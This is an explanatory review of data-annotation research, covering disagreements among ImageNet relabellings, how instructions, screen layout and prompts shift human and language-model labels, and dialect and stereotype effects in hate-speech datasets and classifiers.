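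### How far the relabellings agree

Volkov and colleagues compare the share of multi-label images in ReImageNet with the shares in four earlier relabellings, and the highest is three times the lowest:

| Relabelling | Images in the comparison | Share with several labels, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 11.0 |
| ReaL | 50,000 | 14.9 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3 |
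| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6 |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 33.3 |

These figures measure slightly different things. The lowest covers only images that a model had flagged as suspicious, and the workers could choose at most two labels. ReaL's share includes images that no rater saw, which the researchers assumed had one label. Without those images, it would be about 30 per cent. ReImageNet's share of 33.3 per cent is the highest partly because, as the team points out, its annotators began with a rule to label every visible object. The team later abandoned that rule. The share also includes about 900 images whose labels all describe one object, such as a woollen cardigan labelled both "cardigan" and "wool".

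Whether the original label is right is a simpler question, but the relabellings often disagree on that too. Guo compared ReaL with ReImageNet in November 2026, leaving out the 2 per cent of images about which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure:

| | Right according to ReaL | Wrong according to ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| Wrong according to ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

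ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for 86 per cent of images. Most of the labels are right, so much of this agreement could be chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only 0.39. 9,858 of the original labels are wrong according to at least one relabelling, but only 31 per cent of those are wrong according to both. One reason for the difference is that ReaL's raters accepted none of the proposed labels for about 6 per cent of all images, and Guo counts the original label as wrong for these images, whereas ReImageNet's annotators could label anything they noticed.

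### Plain errors and new rules

Changes to a label happen for different reasons. Anyone who looks at the first photograph below would agree with its correction, but the later changes need special knowledge or follow from a decision about how to label:

| Original label | New label | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pier | Suspension bridge, cliff | The photograph shows a bridge |
| Saharan horned viper | Sidewinder | The snakes look nearly identical, but the team traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah |
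| Barbershop | Barbershop, television, wall clock and others | The team now allows several labels |
| Agaric | Agaric, mushroom | The team now adds the broader class automatically |

The barbershop and agaric labels are still correct. The estimate of nearly 20 per cent counts labels like these as errors, which confuses incomplete labels with false ones.

Changing a class's definition can turn wrong labels into right ones. Kisel and colleagues describe an expert's review of ImageNet's class for the black-footed ferret, an endangered wild species. Almost all the images showed pet ferrets, so almost all the labels were wrong. The group then renamed the class "domestic ferret", which made most of the existing labels right. Renaming is a sensible way to save the images, but it makes the error rate depend partly on whether a team corrects the labels or the definitions. ReImageNet's researchers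 preferred revising a class name to discarding images, which probably lowered their count of wrong labels.

Some ImageNet photographs remain ambiguous however carefully annotators look at them. In one, a person at what looks like a festival has white stripes on their face, which the annotators took for body paint. In another, a woman on a beach has a similar substance on her skin, which they took for sunscreen. Volkov and colleagues say that the substance could be body paint or sunscreen in either picture, and that the annotators could only make an educated guess from the background.

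The 3,008 labels that both teams rejected, about 6 per cent of the images in Guo's comparison, are the best available guide to the number of plain errors. The teams used different annotators and rules, so a label that both rejected is unlikely to be wrong only under one team's rules. The figure is still rough, because some of these errors would be obvious only to an expert and both teams may have missed others. The 6,850 labels that only one team rejected include cases where the relabellers made a mistake and cases where the answer depends on the definition.

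### Images that every model gets wrong

Benchmark designers often look for difficult images by keeping those that good models misclassify. But a correct answer also counts as a misclassification if the label is wrong. Guo measured how often this happens by running 66 supervised classifiers on the validation set. All 66 misclassified the same 1,892 images. According to ReImageNet, 61 per cent of these have a wrong label (excluding the few with an unsure annotation), compared with 11.1 per cent of all images. According to ReaL, 69 per cent of the 1,892 have a wrong label.

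All 66 models fail on about one in five of the wrongly labelled images but only about one in 60 of the correctly labelled ones, so selecting the images that models fail on concentrates wrong labels. Each time the share of images kept halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. Another 26 per cent of the 1,892 images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have named one of the others. Only 11 per cent are the kind a designer would want, with a single labelled object, correctly labelled, that no model could name.

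Human relabelling found wrong labels on 67 per cent of the replication's new images that all 66 models got wrong, well above the 46 per cent Guo had predicted from the old images. When two recent language models judged the same images, Guo estimated the share at 53 per cent after correcting for the models' known error rates. The result therefore depends on who does the relabelling, although all these figures are far above the rate of wrong labels in the whole test set.

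Some images remain hard for models even after their labels have been checked. Guo took 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 models got wrong and kept the 444 for which both relabellings confirmed the original label and no other. Models not used in the selection scored 44 per cent on these, compared with 22 per cent on the full 5,735 and 79 per cent on the whole validation set.

Wrong labels have reached published benchmarks too. ImageNet-Hard is a test made of images that the model CLIP could not classify in any of 324 zoomed views, and about half of them come from the ImageNet validation set. Guo finds that the benchmark accepts no correct label for 32 per cent of these. When Guo added ReImageNet's labels to the accepted answers, the top score among 103 models rose from 62.5 to 70.5 per cent. This method still rewards models for repeating wrong original labels, so Guo also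 scored them with only ReImageNet's labels, on the images that contain an ImageNet class. The same model then gained one point, from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent, because it lost credit for many answers that had matched a wrong label.

The ranking of the 103 models changed little under either rule. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.95 with the added labels and 0.93 with ReImageNet's alone. At 0.93, about 96 or 97 of every 100 pairs of models stay in the same order. Under the stricter rule, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The benchmark consists of difficult images, where corrections ought to matter more than usual, and the result agrees with what Northcutt and colleagues found for the full validation set.

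Comparisons between different kinds of model are less stable. EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 18.8 points on the original labels and by 13.7 points on ReImageNet's. The corrected labels would seldom change a choice between two supervised networks. But the original labels exaggerate the gap between language models and specialised classifiers by about five points, because the classifiers learned from labels with the same mistakes as the test.

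## The same items labelled under different instructions

The teams that relabelled ImageNet changed the question, but most also changed the annotators, the software and the list of suggested classes, so nobody can say exactly how much the question alone affected the labels. Researchers can isolate its effect by giving the same items to several groups of similar people, varying only the instructions, and comparing the answers.

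Suppose an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. To find out whether a photographed dog is allowed, the landlord could show people the rule and ask whether the dog breaks it. Or the landlord could ask only whether the dog has any of those features, and let a computer apply the rule. The second method is also attractive because descriptive labels are cheap and many datasets already contain them. Logically, the two methods should give the same result. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do.

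### Describing an item and judging it

The team wrote four rules, modelled on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. Each rule forbids three features, and an item breaks the rule if it has any of them:

| 2,000 items of each kind | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
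| Photographs of meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Photographs of dogs | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion and similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk. Nobody labelled the same kind of item under more than one set of instructions, and 20 people labelled each item under each set. The "describers" answered three yes-or-no questions about the features and never saw the rule. If a describer said any feature was present, the researchers counted a violation. The "judges" read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision.

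The describers' answers implied more violations than the judges' answers did for all four kinds of item. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than eight points for clothing and comments. If 12 of 20 describers find a forbidden feature in a meal but only 8 of 20 judges say it breaks the rule, a majority vote will ban the meal under one set of instructions and allow it under the other. The two sets of answers differed significantly for 37.8 per cent of the meals but only 3.5 per cent of the comments. Among contentious meals, where at least 20 per cent of the describers disagreed with the rest, the share was 63 per cent.

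Part of the gap could come from combining three answers into one. If people wrongly report an absent feature 3 per cent of the time, three questions will produce a false violation about 9 per cent of the time. But the judges also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often than the describers did, so people seem more reluctant to call a feature present when they know it would break a rule.

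The judges' answers may also have differed because they knew more about the situation. An outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. The researchers therefore told a third group of people what the descriptions were for, such as finding clothes suitable for an office or school, but still asked only about features. This group's answers also differed from the judges'. For meals and dogs, the extra context did not significantly change the descriptions. On a sample of the items, the researchers also tested two other changes: asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it, and asking about the features before the judgement. Neither made a significant difference.

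Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the judges gave items the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks a rule may harm its owner, whereas wrongly calling it large only describes it badly. This is plausible, although the rules were fictional and the experiment didn't measure how much the judges cared about false accusations. The size of the gap also depends on the items. The researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature could arguably be present, so their set probably had more borderline cases than an ordinary collection would.

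### The effect on trained models

The researchers trained the same kinds of model on either the descriptions or the judgements and compared the models' predictions with the judges' answers on new items. Models trained on descriptions were less accurate and more often predicted violations where the judges saw none. On average, switching from judgements to descriptions reduced accuracy as much as adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise or removing 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, using a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1 per cent, while training the smaller model on judgements improved it by 5.5 per cent. Results for comments varied a lot between training runs, so this comparison is less certain than the overall finding.

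The test favours models trained on judgements because the judges' answers are the answer key. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce human decisions about rules, but it doesn't show that the judges were right. A landlord who wants a strict size limit might prefer the describers' answers or direct measurement. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first or to judge first and then justify the judgement, and they point out that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. The experiment does show that descriptive labels can be a poor substitute for judgements about the same items. The team found this substitution in systems that check clothing on construction sites and supervise online exams.

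### Personal opinions and written criteria

Instructions can also tell annotators whose standard to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish a descriptive approach, which invites annotators' own views, from a prescriptive one, which asks them to apply a single view set out in written guidelines. (Both differ from the judges' task above, in which people decided whether an item broke a rule.)

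They tested these approaches on 200 Twitter posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Three groups of 20 people in the UK labelled every post as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions and was told to disregard what other people might think. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question with only a short definition of hate speech as abusive content that targets a protected group or its members.

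| Instructions | Average agreement, per cent | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. The annotators agreed 73.9 per cent of the time, but the published figures imply that people answering at random in the same overall proportions would have agreed about 67 per cent.

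Members of the control group agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Asking for an objective judgement therefore made little difference without detailed guidelines. Many datasets fall somewhere between the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and considered five very close to one approach or the other, four moderately close, and two not clearly aligned with either.

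### Why agreement under strict rules is not truth

The rise in kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 shows that annotators can follow detailed guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines give the right answer. The tutorial for another experiment, reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), includes a tweet that asks why nobody is boycotting a sports team with a racist name. The tweet repeats the name but objects to it, and the tutorial classifies it as offensive language but not hate speech. Other researchers could decide that every slur is hate speech, or that a tweet against racism is neither hateful nor offensive. If three groups of careful annotators each followed a different one of these rules, the members of each group could agree perfectly, but the groups would label the tweet differently. Agreement within a group would show only that its rule was clear and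 that the annotators had followed it. The researchers would need to justify their choice of rule separately, because they told annotators to apply it even if they disagreed with it.

Agreement is still useful for checking the work. Under a prescriptive approach, disagreement means someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and researchers can correct either problem. When annotators give their own opinions, a low kappa may reflect real differences of opinion, careless answers or both.

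Detailed rules don't guarantee agreement either. The three native speakers who labelled *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of 10,000 Persian tweets, followed detailed written guidelines based on a pilot study. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful, but only 0.51 on implicit hate, which includes sarcasm and indirect historical references. The researchers then used majority votes and discussion to give each tweet one label.

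### Screens and question order

Annotators given identical definitions can still label differently because of how the screen presents the task. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five versions of a labelling task. Everyone saw the same tutorial and could reopen the definitions at any time. In each version, three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech.

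| Version of the task | Offensive language, per cent of answers | Hate speech, per cent of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

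The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators could choose both labels, but some may have stopped after choosing one. Seeing the labels together may also have led them to focus on the difference. The researchers could not separate these explanations, and regretted not testing a single screen with the labels in reverse order. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they chose each label less often when it came in the second round. This fits with tiredness, which the researchers suspected but did not test.

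Using a single screen may not always lead to fewer offensive-language labels. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled 40.0 per cent of tweets as offensive on a single screen, but only 35.4 or 33.8 per cent on separate screens, depending on the order.

The researchers also compared the most common label for each tweet between versions. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. The screen design caused only part of this disagreement, because each version had different annotators, and the majority label from three people can easily change when different people do the labelling.

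The effect on trained models was modest. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, on the answers from each version and tested it on answers from all five. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on tweets with and without the label) was 0.77 after training on the single-screen answers and between 0.79 and 0.80 after training on the others. Models did no better when the test answers came from the same version as their training data.

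### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text, but in 2023 nobody knew whether task design would affect models too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models from three families, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They kept the definitions fixed and created 12 designs by varying whether the model answered the two questions together or separately and in which order, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to give a confidence score.

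The median kappa was 0.91 when a model relabelled the tweets under the same design, 0.76 when the design changed, and 0.54 between the models and the human majority. Depending on the model and the design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent. A researcher who tested only one design could therefore get consistent labels and wrongly assume that they would stay the same after a reasonable change to the task. Agreement between repeated runs is also weaker evidence than agreement between people, because the runs all come from one annotator.

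For the fairest comparison with people, Reiter and colleagues left out the designs that asked for confidence scores. Across the remaining designs, the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points for models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The models' designs were not the same as the people's, so this does not prove that models are generally more sensitive to design. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7. Testing instructions on people therefore won't reliably predict how a model will respond to them.

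Showing models six tweets at a time lowered their offensive-language labels by an average of 5.9 points, but raised hate speech labels in three models and lowered them in four. Asking for confidence raised offensive-language labels by 2.3 points.

Reiter and colleagues kept the wording fixed, but other experiments show that wording also affects the labels. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, researchers rewrote a prompt without changing its intended meaning. Rearranging its clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by about 3 points, which could have been chance. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also found that prompts with the same meaning could produce different labels, particularly in tasks that depend more on interpretation than on factual knowledge.

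A model may also give the expected label without using the definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance could change substantially when researchers replaced label names with neutral codes or swapped the definitions of two labels. A model that labels hate speech correctly may therefore be relying on its existing associations with the term "hate speech", so a researcher who rewrites the definition cannot assume that the labels will change to match.

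### Examples that annotators copy

The examples in instructions can have more influence than their writers intended, especially when annotators write new items. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks, most of which test question answering. Crowd workers had written the items after seeing a few examples. For each benchmark, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the examples and searched for it in the collected items. On average, the pattern appeared in 73 per cent of the examples and 61 per cent of the collected items.

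One part of the MC-TACO benchmark tests whether a system knows how long events usually take. All three examples in its instructions used the phrase "how long", and so did 87.6 per cent of the questions that people then wrote, though they could have asked about duration in many other ways.

"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so a shared pattern doesn't prove copying. To test for it, the researchers asked graduate students to write questions from instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68 per cent of the questions written with examples and 38 per cent of those written without them. For another benchmark, Quoref, questions asking for someone's name fell from 32 to 8 per cent when the researchers removed the examples. Only ten people took part, so the percentages are rough, but the differences support the idea that examples encouraged copying. Unlike in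 the experiments with tweets, the items themselves differed between instructions, because the participants wrote them.

Copying can also make a benchmark too easy. On seven of the benchmarks, Parmar and colleagues trained models on all the training data and compared their scores on test items with and without the common pattern. Smaller models had an average F1 score of 56.4 on items with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. Larger models' scores were closer, at 54.8 and 53.4. They recommend using more varied examples and showing different ones to different annotators.

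### Who decides how data are read

In commercial annotation, the customer usually chooses the categories. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on fieldwork at two annotation companies in 2019. One, in Buenos Aires, had about 200 data workers. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East. The researchers observed the work and conducted 24 interviews, some with managers at other annotation companies and staff at a company that used labelled images.

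In one project in Sofia, a Spanish client supplied photographs of damaged cars, step-by-step instructions and its own labelling software. Annotators outlined each damaged area and classified its type and severity. The project manager did not know what the labels were for. When annotators gave inconsistent answers, the company called them into the office to work through the differences.

For a face-recognition project, another client emailed a list of two sexes, four age ranges and seven ethnicities. The list had no separate category for people from the Middle East, although most of the annotators came from there. The annotators told the researchers the classifications seemed straightforward, and the project manager said nobody had asked him about them.

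In a Buenos Aires project, a prospective client wanted the company to count vehicles at a petrol station but gave no list of categories, leaving the annotators to choose them. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category, and tried to guess what the client would want. To save time, each annotator counted only one category, and the quality analyst worried that the company could not check their accuracy. The client would not pay for a second count.

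When annotators were unsure, they asked a reviewer, who could pass the question to a team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client. Staff at both companies broadly defined quality as doing what the client expected. One reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along.

Miceli and colleagues interpret this as "symbolic power", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose a classification that people come to accept as natural. Their evidence strongly supports the claim that clients had the final say in these projects, but it is less clear that annotators considered the categories natural. Many of the interviews in Sofia took place in limited English, and an annotator who called a task easy may have meant only that the instructions were easy to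 follow. The researchers also did not test whether other instructions would have produced different labels. They acknowledge that workers found clear rules helpful and do not claim that standardisation is harmful in itself. They want clients to record who chose the categories, who settled disagreements and whose product the labels were meant to serve.

### When instructions can define a label

A client who wants software to find scratches on rental cars is entitled to decide what counts as a scratch. Röttger and colleagues make a similar case for content moderation, where a social media company needs models that apply its policy consistently. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and object to it, which they cannot do if each annotator applies a private one.

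This defence is strongest when the question is about the rules themselves. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), 36 annotators labelled tweets using a scheme based on Twitter's hateful conduct policy at the time. If the researchers want to know which tweets broke that policy, an annotator's personal opinion of it is irrelevant. An annotator can be wrong about what the policy says, so the labels can be checked against it.

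The written rules also have to contain enough information for new annotators to apply them. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a published set of labelling rules for which independent annotators reached an alpha of only about 0.43. When a model's label differs from the official one in such a dataset, the model may have misapplied a clear rule, the rules may not determine the right label, or the official label may contradict the rules. Giving the rules to people who did not help write them is a good test of whether they define the labels fully.

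More detailed instructions can't fix categories that overlap. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) studied sentences from commercial documents that experts wanted to sort by their main selling point, such as efficiency, user experience or safety. The experts wrote nine yes-or-no criteria for three categories. Annotators had trouble applying a few criteria consistently, which clearer wording might fix. But nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. A sentence that describes a machine as both cheaper and safer makes both claims, however precisely cost and safety are defined. The designers have to allow two labels or decide which claim takes priority.

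A label that follows good rules can still be wrong for a different question. If a tweet complies with Twitter's policy but most readers find it hateful, "not hateful" is a correct label for enforcing the policy and a wrong one for a survey of readers.

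## Stereotypes and dialect in labels for offensive language

Readers can disagree about whether a tweet is offensive because not all of them know its dialect. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", and speakers of the dialect do not take it as an insult. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran both sentences through Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 per cent for toxicity, and the African American English version scored 95 per cent. Perspective had been trained on labels from crowd workers who had seen only the text, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in datasets of human labels.

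### Dialect and labels in two sets of tweets

The study used two popular datasets. One has 24,783 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none", and the other has about 100,000 labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". A program estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. Its makers had built it from US census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations.

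The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or "abusive" (0.35). The correlation with "hateful" was only 0.14, and it fell to 0.05 without the tweets that contained a reclaimed slur. No single word accounted for the correlations with "offensive" and "abusive".

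This correlation doesn't prove that annotators misjudged the tweets. The search for the smaller dataset started with 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and the African American tweets that such a search finds may really be more offensive than the rest.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and counted its false positives, which are tweets that it called offensive or abusive although the annotators had not:

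| Training data | False label | African American English, per cent | White-aligned English, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Offensive | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0 | 4.5 |

The classifiers had therefore exaggerated the pattern in the labels. They mislabelled even tweets that annotators had found nothing wrong with. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the classifier in the top row was right more often on African American tweets (94.3 per cent) than on white-aligned ones (87.5 per cent). This is probably because most of the African American tweets in that dataset were labelled "offensive", so a classifier that overused the label was usually right about them.

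For new tweets, the same classifier gave an average probability of being offensive of 38.7 per cent for African American English and 18.5 per cent for white-aligned English. For tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0 per cent for Black authors and 13.5 per cent for white authors. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so calling the gap a bias assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data.

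### Telling annotators who probably wrote the tweet

To find out whether annotators' knowledge affects the label, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers judged them, with five workers from each group per tweet. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

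| What workers knew | Offensive to me, per cent | Could offend someone, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9 | 42.5 |
| Likely dialect | 23.2 | 33.1 |
| Likely race of the author | 18.0 | 30.1 |

All the differences from the text-only group are statistically significant except the small drop from 26.9 to 23.2.

Every group in the experiment judged the same tweets, so the choice of tweets cannot explain the result, though it could explain the correlation. The experiment therefore shows that the label depends partly on what annotators know or are told.

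The reason the labels changed is less clear. The instructions for the second and third groups also said that certain words, such as the suffix "-ass", are harmless in African American English or when Black people use them. The race version included solved examples, and one of them marked a Black author's joke about getting "my black ass handed to me" at basketball as not toxic. Some workers may have followed these hints. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers mention. The paper gives no results for white-aligned tweets, which would have shown whether the longer instructions made workers more lenient in general.

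### Which beliefs go with which ratings

About three quarters of the workers were white, so their race might explain the labels. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Annotators with Attitudes* and also measured annotators' beliefs. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", five were harmless posts in African American English without swearing, and five contained swear words but were otherwise innocent.

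The participants then answered questions on seven attitudes. The questions on racist beliefs came from an established scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. Others concerned free speech, the harm done by hate speech, tradition, "correct" English, empathy and altruism. The table shows some of the correlations with people's average ratings, and a dash means that the researchers reported no association:

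| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

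Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common. Racist beliefs share about 33 per cent of their variation with ratings of anti-Black posts, but less than 1 per cent with ratings of posts in African American English.

The higher figure is partly due to the method. Each person's rating is an average over five posts, which smooths out reactions to individual posts, so beliefs would predict a single label less well. The scale and the posts also overlap, so the correlation partly measures the same opinion twice. One post says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and a person who agrees with such statements on a questionnaire is unlikely to rate the post as racist.

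The annotators' race made little difference to their ratings. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly on whether these posts were racist. They also did not differ on how offensive the posts in African American English were, although the researchers had expected white annotators to rate them as more offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which combined the dialect with swearing. The annotators' race again had no detectable effect on ratings of posts in African American English, but conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

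The team also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this analysis a pilot.

### Warmth, competence and hate speech

Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, asked whether labels also depend on what annotators think of the people a post mentions. They used the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that people judge groups mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). According to an earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), people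 in the United States tend to see the rich as competent but cold, the elderly as warm but incompetent, and the homeless as neither warm nor competent.

The researchers recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who passed checks on whether they understood the task. About half were Democrats and half Republicans. Participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and homosexual people. They scored each from 1 to 8 on friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The researchers averaged the first three scores to measure the group's warmth and used the intelligence score alone to measure its competence.

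The participants then labelled 56 posts, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. The researchers took the posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, and picked ones on which the original annotators had disagreed. In one post, the writer complains that everything on Instagram is in Portuguese now and adds "Build that Wall!"

Participants labelled 3 per cent more posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point they gave its competence. Warmth had no significant effect. The effect of competence is statistically clear but small. Someone who rated a group's competence at 1 and labelled three of the seven posts about it as hateful would be expected to label about 3.7 of them if they rated its competence at 8.

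The team checked this with a Rasch model, which psychologists use to score tests. It gives each annotator a tendency to see hate speech and each post a threshold:

log-odds of a "hate" label = annotator's tendency − post's threshold

Each extra point of competence raised the log-odds of a "hate" label by 0.07, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of that label to 51.7 per cent.

Participants also disagreed less with others about groups they considered competent. Each extra point went with 25 per cent lower odds of disagreement. (The paper's formula for disagreement actually counts the people who gave the same answer, which would reverse this result. Davani and colleagues treat it as disagreement everywhere else, so the formula is probably a slip.)

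These results show an association, but nobody changed the participants' stereotypes to see whether their labels would change too. Davani and colleagues suggest that people protect groups they respect and overlook attacks on those they don't. But participants who think well of immigrants may also differ from others in politics or experience, and either could affect the labels.

### The same test on a finished dataset

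The researchers next examined the labels in the Gab Hate Corpus, the kind of data people use to train classifiers. Eighteen trained student assistants had labelled the posts, with at least three reading each one. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.23. A version of kappa that adjusts for the rarity of one label gives 0.67, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 84 per cent.

Nobody had asked these assistants about their stereotypes, so the team measured stereotypes in the English language instead. It used word vectors, lists of numbers calculated from which words appear near one another in Wikipedia. Words used in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity. A group's competence score is its average similarity to 192 words about competence:

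competence of a group = average of cos(group word, competence word)

The warmth score works the same way, with 184 words. "Man" had the highest competence score (0.22), and "elder" had the highest warmth score (0.19).

The assistants disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups with higher competence or warmth scores. By the published coefficients, the odds of disagreement were about 41 per cent lower when a group's competence score was 0.1 higher, and about 23 per cent lower when its warmth score was 0.1 higher. This agrees with the survey, but the labels themselves do not. The assistants' majority vote was less often "hate" for posts about groups with higher competence scores, whereas the survey participants had seen more hate in posts about groups they considered competent.

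Davani and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the assistants were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training stressed the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. The other is that Gab's users may write more hateful posts about groups with low scores. The survey used seven posts per group, but the corpus contains whatever people posted, so a difference in labels could reflect a difference in the posts. The first dialect study had the same problem until its experiment held the tweets constant.

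### The classifiers' mistakes

Finally, the team trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus. Two started from the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and the third was a support vector machine, an older technique that works from word counts. The researchers trained each kind 100 times on a random 80 per cent of the posts and tested it on the rest. None was very good, with average F1 scores of 0.48 for both BERT and RoBERTa and 0.35 for the support vector machine.

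All three produced more false alarms for groups with low scores. The table shows the coefficients, and a negative number means that mistakes become rarer as the score rises:

| Mistake and score | BERT | RoBERTa | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, by competence | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| False alarms, by warmth | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Missed hate speech, by competence | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
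| Missed hate speech, by warmth | −0.04 | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

For BERT, a one-point increase in a group's competence score was associated with 20 per cent fewer false alarms. The researchers presumably rescaled the scores, since no raw score exceeded 0.22. The 2021 version of the paper tested only BERT and concluded that false alarms and missed hate speech were both more common for groups seen as cold and incompetent. But RoBERTa, tested later, missed hate speech more often for groups seen as more competent, so only the result for false alarms holds across all three models.

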